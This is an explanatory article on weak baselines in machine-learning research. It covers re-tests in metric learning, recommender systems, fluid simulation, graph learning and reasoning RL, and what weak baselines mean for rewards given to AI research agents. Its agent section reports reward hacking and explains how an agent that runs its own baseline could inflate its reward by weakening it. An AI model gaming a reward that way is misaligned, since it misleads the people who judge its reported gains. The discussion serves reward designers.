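# Beating a baseline as a reward for AI research agents, and the problem of weak baselines

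## Baselines, tuning, and how an improvement becomes a reward

In machine-learning research, a baseline is the existing or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. A typical paper claims that its new method scores higher than a baseline on some shared test. The gap between the two scores can be wide because the new method is good or because the baseline is weak. Researchers often put less care into the baseline than into the new method, and many published gains have shrunk once somebody tuned both equally. The problem now matters beyond published papers, because researchers have begun to build AI systems that run machine-learning experiments on their own, and they train or steer some of those systems by how far they beat a baseline.

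### One comparison, from training to test

Suppose a team has an image classifier, a program that names the animal in a photograph. The classifier is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions of internal numbers. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the network gets most of its practice photographs right. A colleague proposes a replacement with a different internal design that names the animal correctly in 92% of new photographs.

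That figure means little without the existing classifier's score on the same photographs. If the existing classifier scores 90%, the replacement is two percentage points better, but if it scores 94%, the team should keep the existing one. The existing classifier is the baseline, and the improvement margin is the new score minus the baseline's score.

Before training starts, a person or program has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that the training itself does not learn. They include how large each adjustment should be (the learning rate), how many times the network goes through the photographs, and how strongly to discourage it from memorising them. Nobody can work out the best values on paper, so people try many settings and keep the one that scores best. This is called tuning, and a method's tuning budget is the number of runs, or the amount of computing, used to tune it.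 *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) studies optimizers, the algorithms that make the step-by-step adjustments, in language models. It lists nine groups of settings that need attention before AdamW, the usual baseline in that area, counts as a strong one.

To compare settings, the team needs photographs that the network did not train on, since a network can score well on familiar pictures by memory. It needs another set for the final score. The best of fifty settings wins partly because it happens to suit the photographs used for the comparison, so its score on them overstates how well it will do elsewhere. The team therefore splits its photographs three ways. The network learns from the training set, the team picks settings on the validation set, and nobody who builds or tunes the classifier has access to the held-out test set until all choices are final. A dataset's role depends on how the team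 uses it, whatever the team calls it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that data used only to decide when to stop training is still development data.

Textbooks warn strongly against tuning on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately did this on two small image tasks and three language tasks to measure how much it inflates scores. It did inflate them, but often by little compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. That is reassuring about comparisons in which every competitor tunes on the test set in the same way, but not about those in which one side tunes and the other doesn't. Locking the test set doesn't fix that imbalance either, because a poorly tuned baseline will score badly even on clean data.

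### Research agents and what a reward does to them

A research agent is a language-model system that proposes, codes and runs machine-learning experiments with little human help. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's job as producing an artefact, such as a trained model or faster code, that gets a high score from a task-specific reward function. Foster and colleagues tested their agents on AIRS-Bench, a collection of 20 tasks from published papers. Each task gives the agent training data, test inputs without the answers, and 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor. The agent can compute a validation score and use it to decide what to try next, but it can't see the true test score.

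Designers can use such a score to steer the agent as it works, by keeping each change that scores better and building the next attempt on it. They can also use it to train the underlying model through reinforcement learning. As *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes it, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, and a reward function scores each one. An update then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever behaviour scores well.

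The update depends only on the score, not on why an attempt scored well or whether the designer would have approved. If the score measures a stand-in for the goal, the training optimises the stand-in. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports it in 32% to 55% of 38 test cases, depending on the agent, on tasks where the goal was faster code for graphics processors.

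Researchers have already applied this kind of training to research. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used the score from each task's grader as the reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using the results from an automated system that coded and ran them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes such a set-up, in which the prompt contains a baseline codebase and a request to improve it. The reward for each idea is the validation accuracy it reaches when run, or zero if its code fails.

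In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, "baseline" also means a quantity that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward, usually an estimate that depends on the input, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. This quantity is part of the algorithm and is unrelated to the rival methods that are also called baselines.

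### Three ways to turn a gain into a number

Suppose an agent built the replacement classifier, and the agent's designers want to reward it for the improvement. The baseline scores 90%, the agent's classifier scores 92%, and a reference, which might be the best published result on these photographs, scores 95%. Rewards for research agents mostly take one of three forms, each calculated in the table. The last column repeats the calculations with a properly tuned baseline, which scores 91.5%.

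| Form | Calculation | Baseline at 90% | Baseline tuned to 91.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | new − baseline | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Ratio, here of mistakes | baseline ÷ new | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 | 8.5 ÷ 8 = 1.06 |
| Normalised score | (new − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline) | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 0.5 ÷ 3.5 = 0.14 |

The agent's classifier is identical in both columns. Three quarters of the difference was available to anyone willing to tune the old one.

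The simplest form of reward is the difference between the agent's score and the baseline's, though benchmarks tend to modify it. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) divides the difference by the baseline's published score to get a percentage improvement, and sets the result to zero when the agent fails to beat the baseline. The percentage depends on which score is used. With the numbers above, the improvement is 2.2% if one counts correct answers and 20% if one counts mistakes.

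Improvements in speed are usually measured as a ratio called speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. A kernel that gave wrong outputs earned nothing. A correct one earned 0.3 plus its speedup over the standard version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so a correct kernel that ran twice as fast earned 2.3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives PyTorch's own compiler, with its default backend, as its example of a baseline. Claims about faster training also use a ratio, but it can be defined in more ways. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the resource can be steps, computation or seconds, and the target can be a final or an intermediate score.

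When the reward is a speedup ratio, a baseline that is too slow inflates the reward by the same factor. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) had an agent speed up a kernel. The resulting program was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had actually started from. The naive draft was therefore about five times slower than the fair baseline, and the 10.6 figure includes that entire factor. Chen remarks that in loops of this kind the measurement is also the reward signal, so the agent learns to produce whatever the measurement rewards, including defects.

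The normalised score puts tasks with different units on one scale, from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the reference. It is somewhat more robust to a weak starting point than a ratio, which has no upper limit. As long as the new score is below the reference, a lower starting point still raises the result, but never past 1. When the starting point and the reference are close together, however, small gains can produce very large scores. With a reference of 90.5%, an improvement from 90% to 92% would count as 4.0. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which scores language models on how well they tune hyperparameters, uses this formula and limits every result to between −1 and 1 for that reason.

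"Normalised" covers several different calculations, so readers need to know what the two ends of the scale are. *FML-bench* (2026) divides the improvement by the full range of the metric, which would turn the classifier's 0.40 into 0.02. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) divides the agent's score by the reference and leaves the baseline out, which would give 0.97. The scale can also change over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing the upper reference with stronger models as work went on, and cautions that combined scores are comparable only under the same set of references.

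Improvement is sometimes measured from a starting point other than a competing method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the safety research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Their score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matches a copy trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, over 800 hours of combined agent time. Neither end of the scale depends on the four earlier methods, so tuning them poorly could not have raised the agents' reward. It could only have made the agents' lead over the researchers look larger, and the two efforts clearly had unequal budgets.

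### How a baseline comes to be weak

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that baselines may be "weak" when researchers did not select them by the same procedure as the new model. That covers tuning. In a wider sense, a baseline is weak whenever it falls short of the best alternative available, and this can happen in several ways:

- The baseline gets too little tuning. The team tries fifty settings of the replacement and three of the old classifier. When *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) put eleven optimizers through equally careful searches, most of the advantage that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW went away.
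- The baseline runs on default settings, or on settings that somebody borrowed from another project. The defaults may suit the team's photographs or they may not, and without tuning nobody knows.
- The team compares against an old version, say the classifier as its authors first published it, although its maintainers have improved it since.
- The implementation is faulty. The team rebuilds the old classifier from its written description and gets a detail wrong. Such errors are easy to miss. In Chen's experiments a default length limit cut off 97.3% of 148 replies from the language model, and the broken code that resulted looked like a limit on the model's ability. The same bug on the baseline's side would pass for a gain.
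- The baseline gets less data or computing. If the replacement trains for 300 passes over the photographs and the old classifier for 100, the margin mixes the new design with the longer training.
- The comparison omits the strongest rival. The old classifier may be in excellent shape while some third method, absent from the paper, scores 93%. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) observes that unless a field has an obvious champion, authors typically pick their competitors by hand, and usually rerun those competitors themselves.

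Researchers can use weak baselines without acting in bad faith. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) observes that researchers who propose a training algorithm have "total control over the baselines". It gives the example of a team that picks a learning rate schedule because it works well with the new technique, without finding out whether it suits the old one. Researchers also have little incentive to tune a baseline well, because a good result with a well-known method earns them little credit, as *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) argues. Safety research has a similar problem, since researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attack that tests it, and a weak attack makes the defence look strong.

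Human researchers have colleagues who may rerun the comparison and reputations to lose, but a research agent trained on a reward lacks these checks. If someone else has fixed the baseline at 90%, subtracting it doesn't change how the agent's attempts rank, so the agent can raise its reward only by scoring higher on the test, through honest work or some other hack. If the agent also runs the baseline, it can raise its reward by lowering the baseline's score too, and reinforcement learning will make whichever behavior worked more likely. Running the old classifier once on its default settings also takes much less work than inventing a better one. Anyone who designs such a reward, or has to judge a gain that an agent reports under one, therefore needs to know who sets the strength of the baseline, and what follows if the agent does.

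## Published gains re-tested with tuned baselines: metric learning and recommender systems

In 2019 and 2020, researchers in metric learning and recommender systems repeated a set of published comparisons, this time tuning the older methods properly. Metric learning trains networks to judge which photographs show the same kind of thing, and recommender systems suggest films, songs or products. In both fields, most of the reported gains shrank a great deal. A few newer methods still outperformed the older ones, and some of the re-testers' own choices are debatable.

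### Metric learning

A metric-learning network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of similar photographs together and those of different ones apart, so a program can match a photograph by finding the nearest embeddings. Image search and face verification use this method. The standard tests use classes that were left out of training. CUB200, for instance, contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The network trains on half of the kinds, and its score, called Recall@1, is how often the nearest neighbour of a photograph from the other half shows the same kind of bird.

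Many new methods in the field are new loss functions. A loss function is the formula that training tries to make small. The two classic ones are simple. The contrastive loss takes a pair of photographs from the same class, at distance d_p, and a pair from different classes, at distance d_n:

contrastive loss = max(0, d_p − m_pos) + max(0, m_neg − d_n)

It penalises the first pair for being further apart than the threshold m_pos, and the second pair for being closer together than m_neg. The triplet loss compares one photograph with two others, one from its own class (at distance d_ap) and one from another class (at distance d_an):

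triplet loss = max(0, d_ap − d_an + m)

This only requires the first distance to be smaller than the second by a margin m. The thresholds and the margin are hyperparameters, and the losses work badly if these are set wrong.

By 2019, papers were often claiming more than double the accuracy of these decade-old losses. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that some of those gains came from the underlying network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on CUB200 and GoogleNet only 41.1%. Other papers used longer embeddings, which also raise accuracy, or cropped their training photographs more elaborately than they described. The code behind one 2019 paper froze some of the network's settings during training, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment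 in the code, this added two points on CUB200.

Some of the low scores for the classic losses seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose code took only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from each batch of N photographs. For a batch of 32, it used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the resulting scores instead of running the losses again. A reward that takes its baseline score from a published table can inherit an error like this even if nobody cheated.

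In most of the papers, the researchers also had no validation set. They checked the network on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the best score. The measures could be misleading too. Untrained networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on a collection of product photographs, using one popular measure of how well the embeddings form clusters.

Recall@1 also has the subtler weakness of depending only on the nearest neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues preferred MAP@R, which is computed for each photograph from its R nearest neighbours, where R is the number of other photographs of its class in the collection. A correct neighbour at position i scores the fraction of the first i neighbours that are correct, and a wrong neighbour scores zero. MAP@R is the sum of these scores divided by R. If R is 10, Recall@1 is 100% whether only the first neighbour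 is correct or all ten are, while MAP@R is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

For their own experiments, Musgrave and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained network and used the same embedding length, batch size and cropping. They gave each loss function 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Each round used four-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training classes into four parts, trained on three and validated on the fourth, and rotated until each part had served for validation. They used the test classes only after the search was complete. They repeated the final training ten times with the best settings and reported the average.

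They tested 13 losses, plus a second version of one of them that used its own procedure for picking informative pairs. The table gives Recall@1 for some of these losses on datasets of birds (CUB200), cars (Cars196) and online products (SOP). The 95% confidence intervals were all within about ±0.6 points.

| Loss function | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network only) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
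| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss from 2006 beat every later loss tested. On the car and product datasets, the best newer loss beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Those leads are well outside the noise, so there has been some progress, but they are relative gains of between 4% and 5%, whereas many papers had reported more than 100%. Metric-learning papers had under-tuned their old baselines and had also consistently left out CosFace and ArcFace, the face-verification losses that led on the cars and products.

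Some of the protocol's choices are open to dispute. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 photographs, which put FastAP near the bottom. When they repeated the bird experiments with batches of 256, FastAP caught up with the rest. They also excluded FastAP as an outlier when they averaged the newer methods' improvement over the classics, although including it would have made the newer methods look worse. They fixed the main learning rate at one value for every loss and tuned only the loss's own settings, so any loss that needed a different learning rate was tested at the wrong one. They tested loss functions rather than complete methods, although the margin loss, for example, came from a paper that paired it with a special way of sampling triplets. They didn't test more elaborate systems that combine several networks or generate artificial hard examples, so their doubts about those systems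 are an extrapolation.

Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, a group at Amazon, had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019). They re-ran 12 methods with the same batch size and, for most of them, the same 64-number embedding. Eleven of the methods had published scores on the car photographs, ranging from 49.2% to 84.2%. In the re-run, those eleven ranged from 60.9% to 77.0%, so the gap between best and worst fell from 35 points to 16. Scores mostly rose for older methods and fell for some of the most impressive newer ones. Part of the rise came from a better network, because several of the older papers had used GoogleNet without batch normalisation, a later improvement. The network doesn't explain why structured clustering rose from 58.1% to 73.3%, because its original paper had already used the improved version.

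The drops are harder to interpret. Ranked list loss did far worse once Fehérvári and colleagues cut its embedding from 512 numbers to 64 and removed some extra tuning steps. They took this as a hint that those extras had produced the high published score. But one could argue that the method was designed for long embeddings and that the re-run handicapped it. The method that wins when all methods share the same settings may not win when each has its best settings.

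The two groups both set out to be fair, but they also disagree about the strength of the triplet loss, a classic baseline. Fehérvári and colleagues found it the worst of their 12 methods, 16 points behind the leader on photographs of cars, and called further comparisons against it obsolete. Musgrave and colleagues found it only 6.4 points behind on the same photographs. The groups used different versions of the loss and searched for settings in different ways. Musgrave and colleagues also object that the earlier study did not address tuning on the test set.

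### Seven neural recommenders against simple methods

The most studied kind of recommender system takes a record of which items users liked, bought or watched, and produces a ranked list of new items for each user. Researchers hide some of each user's history and score the list by how many of the hidden items appear near the top. By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated this work. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) asked whether these networks beat earlier, simpler methods.

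They went through four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and took all 18 full-length papers that proposed a neural method for this task, so that they weren't just choosing weak papers. If a paper's code or data wasn't public, they wrote to all its authors and waited 30 days. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and they could get at least one of its datasets, with the original split into training and test data or enough information to recreate it. Only 7 of the 18 papers met both conditions.

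They then ran the seven methods with the original code, data and measures, and added some simple baselines. One recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those the user already likes, and its similarity formula shows why even a simple method needs tuning. Each item i has a list r_i with one entry per user, which is 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not. The similarity of items i and j is

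s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

The numerator counts the users who liked both items, and the denominator corrects for how many liked each. The hyperparameter h lowers similarity scores, most strongly when few users liked the items. If two obscure films have the same two fans and h is 0, their similarity is 2/2, or 1, the highest possible value, even though the overlap may be a coincidence. If h is 10, it drops to 2/12, or 0.17, while two films with the same 200 fans still get 200/210, or 0.95. Leaving h at 0 therefore gives a noticeably different method, and researchers must also choose how many neighbours to use and how to weight the entries.

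For each baseline and dataset, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings, with the shrink term h ranging from 0 to 1,000 and the number of neighbours from 5 to 800. Most of the original papers gave too little detail on baseline tuning. "Neural Collaborative Filtering" used ItemKNN as a baseline but varied only the number of neighbours.

The table gives the result of one test for each of the seven neural methods, in percent. Each result is a hit rate (how often a hidden item appeared in the top five), recall (the share of hidden items found in a list of the stated length), or precision (the share of the list that was correct). Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared SLIM, a linear model from 2011, only with the two methods that had beaten the simplest baselines.

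| Neural method | Test | Neural | Best simple baseline | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN (2018) | Pinterest, hit rate at 5 | 68.7 | 70.2 | |
| MCRec (2018) | MovieLens 100k, precision at 10 | 30.8 | 33.3 | |
| CVAE (2017) | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 7.7 | 18.4 | |
| CDL (2015) | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 5.4 | 21.4 | |
| Neural Collaborative Filtering (2017) | MovieLens 1M, hit rate at 5 | 54.9 | 49.2 | 55.9 |
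| SpectralCF (2018) | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 18.4 | 29.1 | |
| Mult-VAE (2018) | Netflix, recall at 20 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 25.5 |

The full results were more mixed than one row per method can show. CVAE beat the baselines on two datasets when the recommendation list had at least 100 items, which is longer than most people would scroll. It also beat the older CDL every time, though both methods mostly lost to an adjusted version of ItemKNN. Neural Collaborative Filtering lost to simple baselines on Pinterest. On MovieLens it clearly beat them but narrowly lost to SLIM. On a small dataset called Epinions, CMN was well ahead of every personalized baseline, but recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3% to CMN's 42.0%.

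SpectralCF's reported gain depended on how its data was split. On the MovieLens files that its authors had published, it found 50% more of the hidden items than the best baseline did. But the test portion of those files concentrated on popular films far more than a random sample would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

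The seventh method, Mult-VAE, held up best. It beat every simple baseline in every configuration, by 10% to 20%. Its lead over a carefully tuned SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was at most 5% on the original measures. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tried more list lengths on the Netflix data. Mult-VAE stayed ahead of SLIM on recall, which counts only the hidden items found, but the two were practically level on NDCG, which gives more credit for items higher up the list, and SLIM was sometimes slightly better.

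The re-test put more tuning into the baselines than into the neural methods, the reverse of the original papers. Each baseline got 35 fresh trials, while the neural methods kept their published settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues argue that this is appropriate because the data and procedures were the same, and they left retuning the neural methods for later. But researchers who are comfortably ahead of a weak baseline have little reason to keep tuning, so the published settings may not be the best ones. The old methods also had an advantage because only one of several baselines had to beat the neural method. That might matter for a gap as small as the 1.5 points on Pinterest, but it can't account for 21.4% against 5.4%. The study also has no results for the 11 methods whose code or data nobody could get to work.

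### What the follow-up studies added

A longer study by some of the same researchers, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), dealt with part of this. It covered six conference series and found 26 relevant papers, of which 12 were reproducible. The researchers raised the number of trials per baseline to 50 and added SLIM and other linear models as baselines. They also added matrix factorisation, an older technique that represents each user and item by a short list of numbers and scores a match by multiplying the two lists together.

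Nearest-neighbour methods and similarly simple ones outperformed 8 of the 12 neural methods. When the comparison also included the linear models and matrix factorisation, only one neural method was clearly better than the older ones, and on only one of its datasets. The amount of progress researchers find depends heavily on how many good baselines they include. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues remark that two of the strongest simple methods, which recommend items by following random paths between users and the things they liked, seem to be almost unknown in the field even though both appeared in top-tier venues. The researchers again kept the published settings for the neural methods, except for SpectralCF, which they retuned because of the trouble with its data.

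*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) recounts several later studies that looked more closely at individual methods. In 2020, Rendle and colleagues compared Neural Collaborative Filtering with matrix factorisation in depth and concluded that matrix factorisation's plain multiplication, properly tuned, worked better than the neural network meant to replace it. In 2022 they re-tested iALS, a matrix factorisation method from 2008, and found it still competitive with much newer models. One reason iALS had looked weak is that many papers fix the embedding length at 64 or 128 for all methods "for fair comparison", whereas iALS does very well with lengths in the thousands. Fixing the length has the same drawback as the equal settings in the Amazon study of metric learning, except that here it puts the older method at a disadvantage.

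The evidence is mixed. A 2023 comparison of recommenders based on graph neural networks, which treat users and items as points in a network of links, found that the ranking changed from dataset to dataset. Traditional methods did surprisingly well on some datasets, and at least some of the graph models beat them on others. Bad implementations can also hurt new methods. Hidasi, the lead author of the neural recommender GRU4Rec, and a colleague, Czapp, examined six reimplementations of it by other people. Many lacked features of the original, and some departed so far from its design that their scores could be much lower. Re-testers therefore have good reason to run the original authors' code, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did.

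*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) also found long-established approaches highly competitive with newer methods that try to infer what a user wants. None of the papers it examined had shared code for the baselines, so outsiders could rerun the new methods but couldn't check how the authors had obtained the baseline scores.

### Diffusion recommenders

To find out whether the field had improved since 2019, Benigni and colleagues studied recommenders based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step. In a recommender, the data is the user's history, and the items the model fills in as it removes the noise are its recommendations. The researchers selected the three suitable papers from the diffusion session at SIGIR 2024, a top conference, and the 2023 paper that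 all three build on. The four papers contain nine algorithms, since some include several variants, according to *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), the introduction to the journal issue with the final version of the study.

The researchers ran each method ten times with its authors' settings. They called a result fully reproducible if the published score fell within one standard deviation of their average and the standard deviation was no more than 2% of that average. In the final version of the study, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) report that only 25% of the results passed. The test is strict because, if the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, an honest single run lands within one standard deviation of the average only about 68% of the time, so even sound papers would fail fairly often. Still, some failures were too large to put down to chance. In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*,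 a summary of the study, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach report scores up to 40% away from the published ones for a method called CF-Diff. The scores of another method, GiffCF, varied by 14% to 18% between runs on MovieLens, and its authors had chosen its settings by looking at test results. None of the four papers had reported any variation between runs.

Benigni and colleagues tuned 18 baselines with 50 trials each, allowing up to three days for a single trial and two weeks for a whole search. On every dataset and measure, between four and ten baselines beat CF-Diff, and at least one beat GiffCF. A third method, DDRM, did worse than ItemKNN and SLIM on Amazon book recommendations, and worse on Yelp than Mult-VAE, a baseline that was the one neural method to hold up in the 2019 study. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema note that the baselines also beat the scores reported in the original papers,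 so a careless re-run of the diffusion models can't explain the result.

Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion models may have had less tuning than their rivals. They didn't search for better settings for these models, partly because a full search for such slow models would take more computing than most re-testers have. The study shows that the four papers gave no good reason to think diffusion models recommend better, because their baselines fell well short of what older methods can do. It doesn't establish that diffusion models are worse. Benigni and colleagues hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the new method. That seems right for judging a published claim, though it leaves open how good the new methods would be with 50 trials of their own. Among the re-tests of this period, the metric-learning study by Musgrave and colleagues comes closest to answering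 that kind of question, because it tuned old and new losses with the same search.

Recommender systems researchers have since tried to change their practices. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reports that RecSys, the field's main conference, has had a separate track for reproducibility papers since 2020. In the opening editorial of the journal issue that includes the diffusion study, Jannach and Chen want authors to treat the choice and tuning of baselines as part of the scientific contribution. Under that standard, researchers would have to document the effort they spent on both the old method and the new one.

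## How common weak baselines are in other fields

Researchers in metric learning and recommender systems might be unusually careless about baselines. Measuring how common the problem is requires going through a whole literature and judging, paper by paper, whether each baseline was weak. A few researchers have done something like this, but their criteria differed too much for their percentages to be used to rank fields.

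### Neural networks against fluid solvers

The most careful count of weak baselines comes from computational physics. Engineers simulate air, water and plasma by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary across space and time. A standard numerical solver divides the space into a grid and computes an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce these answers faster.

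McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, and 76 of those claimed to beat the standard solver. They then applied two rules to the main claim of each of the 76.

McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A network is usually less accurate than the solver that generated its training data, and that solver would also run faster on a coarser grid. Without this rule, they point out, a solver on a coarse grid could count as orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. The second rule is to compare against a numerical method that is efficient for the equation, because a poor choice can be hundreds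 or thousands of times slower than a good one.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, and two more may have. The other 14 had strong baselines and tended to claim smaller improvements than the rest.

One of the 60 articles claimed that a learned solver was two to three times as fast as the state of the art on the Poisson equation, which fluid simulations use to find the pressure. The article compared the methods at equal accuracy, so it passed the first rule. But its baseline took almost 20 seconds on a grid of 256 by 256 points, and McGreivy and Hakim solved a problem of that size in 12 milliseconds with LU decomposition, a textbook technique that solves the equations directly. The baseline was the fastest of several versions tried, but the versions named in the article were all iterative methods, which approach the answer in repeated steps and have an advantage only on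 larger problems.

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran the comparisons in ten articles this way, and the stronger baseline beat the machine-learning method in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Machine-learning method | Published claim | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D flow | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, 1D advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
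| Learned correction to a coarse solver, 2D flow | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Learned discretisation, 1D Burgers' equation | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
| Learned Poisson solver | 2 to 3 times faster | about 1,000 times slower |

The 79% depends partly on expert judgement. McGreivy and Hakim mostly re-ran highly cited articles on simple problems, and for many others they relied on their own knowledge of which methods are efficient. Three articles failed the second rule because their abstracts used a weaker baseline than their results or appendix did, so readers could still find the fair comparison in the full text. However, McGreivy and Hakim passed an article whenever they were unsure, and they emailed every article's authors. They got 15 replies, six of which disagreed, and changed six of their 76 entries. The exact percentage is therefore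 uncertain, but many of the verdicts would have to be wrong for weak baselines to be uncommon in this field.

### Graph learning

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, checked whether papers on graph learning, which trains networks on data made of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, reported lower scores for a method than earlier papers had published for the same method on the same dataset. For example, a paper might report 80% for a baseline when an earlier paper had already got 84%. This check doesn't need an expert to pick the best method. Ritzert had a language model extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly below a value that another paper had already published for that method.

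That figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper is counted if even one of its entries fell short. Only 16.8% of individual results did. If shortfalls occurred at random at that rate, a paper with six comparable entries would have a 67% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.832⁶ ≈ 0.67).

"Significantly" is also a fairly loose standard here. When both papers report how much their scores vary between runs, Ritzert applies a standard statistical test at the 5% level, assuming four runs if the number is unknown. When neither reports any variation, every difference counts as significant. Ritzert does not correct for the number of comparisons, although a popular method may have dozens of earlier scores, one of which can easily look better by luck. The pipeline also matches methods by name, and two papers may use the same name for somewhat different networks. But the pipeline will also have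 missed some better earlier scores, since it found only 63.9% of the results it should have in a check on ten papers.

In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured, replacing a paper's score for a method with the best published score for that method closed at least half of the gap to the best method on the dataset. The extreme case is Peptides-struct, a dataset of small protein fragments. The paper that introduced it gave a low score for GCN, a simple and widely used graph network. When properly tuned, GCN was the best method on the dataset, so the low score had made the gains of more elaborate networks look larger than they were.

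### Starting scores in reasoning research

When researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematical reasoning, the natural baseline is the same model before training. Its score depends on how they prompt the model and extract its answers, so they can get the baseline wrong even though they don't have to tune or rebuild anything.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, looked at seven widely shared papers of this kind. They compared each paper's starting score with the one the model's developer had published or one from a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was so low that they couldn't tell how much the training had helped, and quite a few trained models scored worse than the original model did when measured correctly. They suspect mundane causes, such as a prompt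 in the wrong format, a program that failed to recognise correct answers, unsuitable randomness settings, or a length limit that cut replies short.

One of the seven papers had attracted a lot of attention for reporting that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model gained 21.4 points on a set of 500 maths problems when it was trained with random rewards. Rewards for correct answers gave 28.8 points. The model's score before training was about 49% in the paper, but about 64% in the standardised evaluation. Measured from the higher score, the random rewards would have added only six or seven points. If training mainly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format, a better prompt could have done the same.

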